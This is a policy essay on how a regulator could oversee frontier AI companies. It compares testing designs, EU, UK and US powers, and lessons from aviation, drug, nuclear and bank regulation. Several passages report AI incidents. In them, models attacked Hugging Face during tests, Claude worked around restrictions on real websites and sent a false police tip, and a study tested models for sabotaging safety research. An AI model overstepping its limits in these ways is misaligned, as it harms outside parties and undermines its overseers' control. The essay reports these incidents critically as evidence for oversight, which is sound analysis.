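Amodei leaves open who would do the testing. A government agency could do it, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an approach he calls "regulatory markets". The government would decide how much risk was acceptable, and the organisations would compete to develop better and cheaper tests. The government could withdraw authorisation from any organisation that did poor work.

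Private assessors could solve a serious staffing problem. AI researchers are expensive, and Guha and colleagues write that no American agency is in a good position to audit AI. A private assessor can pay higher salaries and hire faster than most governments. But if a company chooses and pays its assessor, it has a reason to choose a lenient one, and assessors have a reason to be lenient. Guha and colleagues write that the independence and accuracy of outside auditors are notoriously difficult to guarantee.

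The regulator could choose the assessor for each model and pay for the work from a levy on the industry. It could also have a second assessor repeat some of the tests. Using private assessors would reduce the number of experts the government needed, but it would still need some to oversee them, because an official who could not run a test would have trouble telling whether somebody else had run it well.

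### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for a long period, with much the same access to its staff, systems and records as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei now wants the law to require them.

Evaluators based inside an AI company differ from ordinary inspectors mainly in what they can see and when. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work. This access was unusually good, but it came after the attack. August writes that teams inside OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble for weeks before anyone outside the company found out. An evaluator who was already there might have seen those early warnings.

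Evaluators without a legal right of access have to work with whatever each company gives them. When Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, they could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A legal right of access would let evaluators apply the same test to every company.

Embedded evaluators cannot stop anything unless a law gives that power to them or to a regulator they can call. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can also end their access or restrict what they publish. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more generally to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei runs the company that is currently winning the race. Embedded evaluators would be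 more useful if they monitored companies for a public regulator and had a legal right to report a danger without asking the company first.

| Design | What needs permission | Who does the testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The company | The agency or the company | May protect established firms |
| Approval agency | Each model | The agency or outside assessors | No agreed test for safety |
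| Authorised private assessors | Each model | Private organisations | Companies may seek lenient assessors |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, unless a law adds it | Outsiders inside the company | Cannot stop a company by themselves |

A government could combine these designs. Amodei's November plan already has an approval power, authorised assessors and embedded evaluators.

### What exists in December 2026

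The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a regulator of frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models to run its own tests, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). But companies do not need its approval before they release a model.

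The office started using its powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models might pose a systemic risk. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

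The EU AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than three months after the office's first requests, neither company had faced a formal investigation or a fine under the AI Act.

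A fine could also lead to a long legal dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was not on any market.

The EU AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. One of the groups, Pour Demain, has recommended at least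 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 and found the planned budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office is also part of the European Commission, whose leaders are politicians, so it is not strictly an independent regulator.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have technical staff who test frontier models. Companies take part voluntarily, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. Neither body can block a model, although CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, can issue export orders.

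The state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amodei describes both, along with Illinois' SB 315, as transparency laws and says it is time to go further.

| Power | EU AI Office | UK institute and CAISI | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can demand documents and access to models | By agreement | Companies publish safety plans |
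| Testing before release | Can test, but release needs no approval | By agreement | Companies test their own models |
| Incident reports | Required for serious incidents | Voluntary | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Publication | Has announced its requests but not the replies | Some evaluations | Companies publish their own reports |
| Orders | Can restrict or recall a model | None | No power to block a dangerous model |
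| Largest fine | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | None | $1 million in California, $3 million in New York |

Congress is considering two bills that would add federal regulation. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act would largely copy the state laws at the national level. The September bill with the daily fines, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord provides for no public authority to receive reports.

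### Would the reporting rules have worked?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

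Existing laws would probably not have required anyone to report the false tip. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe much more likely. The European definition covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A tip that nobody acted on does not seem to meet either definition. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay about the attack on Hugging Face, no state, federal or European rule required OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose that incident either, and both companies did so voluntarily.

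A broader definition would not have been enough, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. If Anthropic took two months to notice the false tip, it could have obeyed the law while the police waited for more than two months. The law therefore needs to require monitoring as well as reporting. For example, it could require companies to keep complete logs of what their models do on outside systems and to review them within a few days. It could also require companies to notify the affected organisation directly, since the police needed to know about the false tip more urgently than a regulator did.

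The monitoring would have to cover tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce this kind of behaviour, because they reward persistence and run many thousands of times. Outside evaluators also work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced. A regulator that tested models would have to follow the same reporting rules, since its tests could produce the same behaviour.

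But a duty to report everything could overwhelm the regulator. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If 20,000 of these required a report, each of the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would have to handle 125. A more sensible rule would require companies to report immediately whenever a model acted on someone else's system without permission, and to summarize other incidents regularly. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory reporting to come with the power to investigate serious incidents. Without that power, the regulator would know only the company's version of what happened.

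### When refusing approval is a halt

A regulator that can refuse approval can impose a halt. If a law forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer has passed a safety test, and no developer can pass, the law forbids the same runs as a moratorium with the same threshold. A moratorium lasts until a fixed date or a political decision, while a refusal lasts until a developer provides good enough evidence. The 2025 statement on superintelligence similarly calls for a prohibition only until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support.

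How much verification the regulator needs depends on what it can block. If it can block only public releases, it needs very little, because customers would quickly notice a forbidden product, but it could not stop a company from using the same model internally. To block internal use, it would need access to the company's logs and probably evaluators on site.

To block training, the regulator would need many of the methods that inspectors would use to enforce a moratorium. It would have to know who owned large numbers of chips and be able to detect unapproved training. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, it might have to account for about 90% of the work done at a cluster like the one in the earlier example, as it would under a ban.

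Requiring approval makes some of this easier. A company that wants to sell its model has a reason to apply and hand over evidence, and the regulator can refuse if the evidence is poor. A domestic regulator also avoids the problem of foreign inspectors reading a company's code. A company that fails the test for one model can continue to sell its others, so it has less reason to defy the regulator than if all its development had to stop indefinitely. But none of these advantages helps the regulator find a developer that never applies, or one that wants a model only for secret internal research.

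Amodei calls a pause infeasible, yet he would let the government block internal training. These positions are compatible if he doubts the feasibility of a long halt for everyone, including China, but not of blocking one American model at a time. A critic who thinks the government could not detect a forbidden training run at a large American company must also doubt that a regulator could block training there. That critic could still support a regulator that controls only public releases, but would have to accept that companies could train and use more dangerous models in private.

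## How have regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and banks dealt with large companies?

American regulators of aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and banks have all made large companies stop profitable activities. They have also missed dangers known to people inside the companies and sometimes to the regulators' own inspectors. These successes and failures matter equally here because several proposals for AI borrow from these regulatory systems.

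### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every new aircraft design itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated part of the work to the manufacturers' staff. Boeing pays the "authorized representatives" on its staff, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

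Delegation was meant to cover routine work and leave new or risky designs to the FAA. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Neither Boeing nor the FAA treated new software called MCAS as critical to safety. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor.

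People at Boeing had seen signs of the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

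The FAA also lost track of the design. In March 2016, Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, during a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

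The Democratic-led committee blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for an aircraft other than the MAX. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, also reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

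However, delegation was also widespread between 2010 and 2018, one of the safest periods in aviation, when only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. Delegation probably works reasonably well for parts that engineers have understood for decades. It failed on something new, when the people who understood it best had no duty to tell the regulator what they knew. Much of what matters in a frontier model is also new.

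### A limit on how many aircraft Boeing could build

The FAA's fines were too small to worry Boeing. In 2015 the company paid $12 million to settle two enforcement cases and 11 other investigations, and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion.

The FAA took stronger action after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. It grounded 171 aircraft and, on 24 January, refused to let Boeing expand MAX production until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control (FAA, 2024). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board also faulted the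 FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts.

Catchpole and Shepardson call the FAA's cap on Boeing's 737 production unprecedented (*Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026). At first Boeing could build 38 a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines, and to 47 in May 2026. Boeing wants to reach 52 eventually. In November 2026 it still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

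The cap did not always restrict production. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that output fell well below 38 a month in 2024 because of investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, so the cap held back production for about half a year at most before the FAA raised it. But for as long as the cap was in force, Boeing knew that it could not exceed it without convincing the inspectors. The FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the accident, which would have given the company far less reason to change.

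The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the certificate that each new MAX needs before it can fly. In September 2025 it began an experiment in which Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, both sets of inspections had produced comparable quality findings, and the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing in July. Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have been unusually careful, but it was still better evidence than the company's word.

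Stricter checks contributed to the long delay of the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. Boeing introduced it in 2017 and once expected to deliver the first one in 2023. The FAA approved it in October 2026, and deliveries should begin in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Customers were waiting for 1,555 MAX 10s. Technical problems also caused some of the delay.

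### Medicines: permission to test as well as to sell

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The system's best-known success was preventing the sale of thalidomide as a sedative, but its early rules still let the drug reach patients. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. But the law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, and Richardson-Merrell had distributed more than two million tablets this way. At least 17 American children were born with defects.

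Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA power over testing. A company now has to submit its plans before it gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. It can also stop a trial at any time with an order called a clinical hold.

The FDA has used these holds to stop several large companies at once. In 2010, some patients in trials of a new type of painkiller needed joint replacements, and the agency halted most trials of such drugs at Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and Regeneron. No company fell behind its American competitors by stopping, because they had to stop too. The agency later let the trials resume with more safety checks. Pfizer abandoned its drug in 2021, after the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 1 that the company's plan for managing the risks was inadequate.

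The FDA's halting of drug trials is probably the closest precedent for a halt to AI development, since it stopped work on products that nobody could yet buy. But the FDA knew which trials to stop because companies had to register them. A company also gains little from a secret drug trial, because it needs the results to get approval, whereas an AI company could use a secretly trained model for its own research without anyone's permission.

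The FDA had less power over a drug once it was on sale. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and a large trial the next year found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking another painkiller. The FDA could not order Merck to change the warning label, so it negotiated with the company for more than a year. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial confirmed the risk. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to require new warnings and further studies.

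Industry fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drug programme. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee for each application, now more than $4 million for most new drugs, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines. The fees paid for extra reviewers, who made approval faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months to 14.

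Reviewers under time pressure may approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data. If they are right, the deadlines caused more trouble than the FDA's reliance on company fees. A drug company has to pay whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it cannot threaten to withhold the fee to get a favourable answer, whereas an AI company that chooses and pays its own assessor can.

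### Nuclear power: a separate regulator, and a slow one

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs, to encourage nuclear power and to keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission's promotion of nuclear power was damaging its work on safety. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's experts revealed doubts about safety that the commission had played down. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a different agency.

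The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a working plant. In March 1987 it learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut both reactors, which stayed closed for about two years. The NRC acted because it no longer trusted the company to run the reactors safely, although neither had failed.

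But a separate regulator can still worry too much about a company's finances. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

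The opposite complaint is that the NRC made nuclear power too slow and expensive to build. An agency that Congress holds responsible for accidents, but not for unbuilt plants, has a reason to keep asking for more evidence. A 2020 study led by MIT researchers found that safety requirements explained part of the rise in construction costs, but falling productivity on building sites and indirect costs such as engineering and supervision also mattered a great deal.

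The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about four years to review the application for the newest large US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, and issued the licence in 2012. Construction took more than a decade, about seven years longer than planned, and the main contractor went bankrupt during the work. Congress nevertheless told the NRC in 2024 to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, and President Trump ordered it in 2025 to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

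If a regulator took four years to review an AI model, the developer would probably have replaced it several times by then, and competitors abroad would have advanced. An AI regulator would therefore need deadlines, but Carpenter's findings suggest that it should also be free to say, when a deadline arrives, that it has not seen enough evidence.

### Banks: inspectors inside the building

Bank supervisors already have something like embedded evaluators. Examiners from federal agencies work inside the largest American banks all year, read internal records and question managers. Two large failures show that examiners can achieve little even with excellent access.

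At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may not have asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the bank's supervisors, reviewed its own conduct in 2017 and found that its examiners had learned in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. An examiner raised them with a senior executive, but the agency had no record of investigating further. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2016, when regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million.

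In February 2018 the Federal Reserve went much further and forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls. The bank could still lend and take deposits, but it could expand one business only by shrinking another. The cap lasted until June 2025. In that time its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

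Unlike a fine, a growth cap does not require anyone to guess in advance how large the penalty must be. The cost of the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo grew every month the bank failed to satisfy the Fed, and shareholders could see the bank falling behind. The cap was also easy to check because banks already report their assets. Even so, the bank took more than seven years to satisfy the Fed.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. Vice Chair Michael Barr published the Fed's review of its own supervision the next month. He reported that supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had been slow to see how serious its problems were and slow to insist that the bank fix them. They were preparing to lower its rating for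 managing interest-rate risk when it failed.

The bank's rapid growth made this worse. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, but stricter rules for larger banks took effect only gradually after it crossed the size threshold, and a new team of supervisors had to learn about it. The findings were confidential, as they usually are in banking, so customers could not press the bank to act on them. Secrecy is easier to justify for banks than for AI companies, because publishing a warning could cause the run on deposits that supervisors want to prevent.

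### How AI differs

The table gives rough judgements about the features that made these industries easier or harder to regulate.

| Industry | Safety tests | Speed of change | Visibility of failure | Harm before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Mature, but weaker for new software | Years | Very high | Mostly to test crews |
| Medicines | Mature trials that can miss rare effects | Years | Often low, because side effects can look like ordinary illness | Yes, to people in trials |
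| Nuclear plants | Mature engineering, little data on major accidents | Decades | High for accidents, low for slow damage | Little before a reactor starts |
| Banks | Useful, but dependent on assumptions about the economy | Months to years | Low until a sudden collapse | No clear moment of release |
| Frontier AI | Immature | Months | Mixed | Yes, during tests and internal use |

Compared with these other regulators, an AI regulator would be at the greatest disadvantage on safety tests and speed. The FAA could tell Boeing what to fix, and the FDA can ask for an established kind of trial. An AI regulator would often have to invent the test while the company was preparing its next model. AI failures, like those of medicines and banks, are also harder to notice than an airliner crash. Anthropic took two months to detect Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

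AI resembles medicines most in that it can cause harm before release, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that could act only when a company applied to sell a model would be in the same position as the FDA before 1962.

All four regulators also gained powers or tightened their rules after something went wrong. Responding afterwards works if the first disaster is limited and someone can undo its cause, as the FAA could by grounding the MAX. It would work much less well for a dangerous model whose weights were already public.

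### What an AI regulator could copy

Several remedies do not depend on mature safety tests. An AI law could require anyone who assesses a model, including the company's own staff, to report serious concerns directly to the regulator, a duty Boeing's representatives did not have. The regulator could also test some of the models itself and compare the results, much as the FAA checked delegated work in 2025.

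Embedded evaluators would need a way to turn what they find into action. At both Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had warnings but no deadline that forced them to act. The law could give a company a fixed time to correct a serious fault, after which a restriction would take effect unless the regulator published its reasons for waiting.

Regulators have also limited companies' growth. Boeing and Wells Fargo, among the largest companies in their industries, both obeyed such limits even though they lost business as a result. This is good evidence that governments can restrain powerful firms. It is weaker evidence that governments could enforce a moratorium, because both companies could continue their existing business and knew how to get the limit lifted.

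A regulator could cap the computing power an AI company uses for research and training until the company fixes a particular problem. That use would be harder to check than the number of finished aircraft or a bank's total assets. The regulator would need a reliable register of chips, as well as records from cloud companies, including those abroad.

A freeze would also hurt an AI company much sooner than a bank. Suppose a regulator froze one company's computing power for 21 months, about as long as the FAA kept Boeing at 38 aircraft a month, while an equal competitor tripled its own every year. By the end, the competitor would have almost seven times as much (3^1.75 ≈ 6.8). By comparison, JPMorgan took more than seven years to become roughly twice the size of Wells Fargo. Few AI companies could stay at the frontier through such a long freeze, and officials might hesitate to impose one. They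 could instead let the company grow at a reduced rate, a form of pacing for one firm.

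## Could an AI regulator stay independent of the companies and the government?

A regulator that can freeze a company's growth or block its next model can cost the company billions of dollars. The company therefore has a strong reason to influence the regulator, and a president who wants to help or punish the company has a reason to control the regulator. These pressures need different safeguards. For example, strict limits on contact with industry do not stop a president from dictating a decision.

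### Money and the law that creates the regulator

Companies can weaken a regulator before it exists by influencing the politicians who will decide its powers. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

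The money came through two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

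The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

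The results do not suggest that AI money can reliably decide elections. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost in November, and Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But donors can gain influence without changing who wins. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and a legislator who was going to win anyway may still be grateful. Other legislators may avoid proposing strict rules because they do not want $8 million spent against them.

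Companies also lobby the politicians who win elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These are small sums for such large companies. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 0.013% increase in that one company's value would cover the industry's entire $180 million in political gifts.

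### Would capture make the rules too strict or too weak?

Some critics think large AI companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell a generic drug. It objects in particular to Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests, which it treats as a restriction on open-source AI.

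The usual reply is that rules can apply only to companies above a certain size, as in Anthropic's June proposal. A company at the proposal's threshold of $500 million in annual AI revenue would spend 4% of that revenue on the $20 million licence in the earlier example, compared with two-fifths of the start-up's money.

A size threshold answers the objection for start-ups but not for a large rival that publishes its models' weights. That company would have to pass the same tests, and might find them harder because it could not recall or fix a published model. There is a good safety reason to treat such a model more strictly, but this would also help companies that keep their weights private. Outsiders would need to see the regulator's evidence to judge whether it had treated both kinds of company fairly.

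The political spending also counts against the idea that large firms generally want strict rules, since OpenAI's president is funding a campaign for light ones. Capture could just as easily produce a weak law that protects companies from a stronger one. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) give the example of facial recognition in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. When campaigners called for bans on police use of it, several technology companies said they supported regulation. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional.

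Brennan and colleagues feared that Amodei's proposals would lead to a similar result, with a federal law requiring companies to disclose some information and stopping states from demanding more. The objection was reasonable given what Amodei supported in June 2025, but his current plan would let the government block models and let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Altman moved in the opposite direction. He told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against a safety provision in a California bill.

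### Karpf's case against industry-led oversight

Even under a strong law, a regulator would depend on people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies. Karpf cites this dependence in arguing against letting Amodei, or the industry generally, decide how to slow AI down. He thinks Amodei is sincere but points out that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they hinder it.

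Karpf mainly criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He expects an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000, a fifth of the entry-level salary, to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason not to annoy the company. Paying evaluators as much as the company's own staff would solve that problem, but he fears the money would come from funders with a stake in Anthropic.

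A government agency would have the same difficulty. Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000, half the salary in those advertisements. There is also good evidence that the prospect of a job can influence officials. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Congress lets some financial regulators pay more than other agencies and could let an AI regulator do the same, but the regulator would be unlikely to match what the companies offer.

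Karpf compares the plan to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting. The comparison fits a commercial assessor better than it fits METR, which has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But METR still needs their permission to study unreleased models. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

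Anthropic says it is acting first while Amodei asks governments to bind its rivals too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that it has promised outside evaluators permanent access. Amodei also admits that the company's own reports are not enough. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In November Amodei added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

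Karpf therefore goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. But his practical objections are strong while the arrangement is voluntary. He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish banks that disobey. The failures at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank show that even legal authority is not enough if supervisors do not act on what they find.

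### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

For most of the past century, Congress tried to protect some regulators from the president by letting him dismiss their leaders only for a good reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had five commissioners who served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

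Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss them. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. The Court also doubted that such agencies had ever been truly independent, since officials who do not have to please the president may try harder to please Congress.

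Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice, and she asked why only the Federal Reserve should keep its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the limits on removing the Federal Reserve's governors because of the country's history of independent monetary policy. Congress cannot protect an AI regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), the Court said Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy".

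The US Congress probably cannot create a fully independent regulator for frontier AI at present. A regulator that could demand documents, refuse approval or fine a company would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at any time, whatever Congress wrote in the law. This applies to both a new commission and the AI Safety Board in the September Senate bill. It also affects the FTC's current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, since the president can now fire a commissioner for being too harsh or too lenient.

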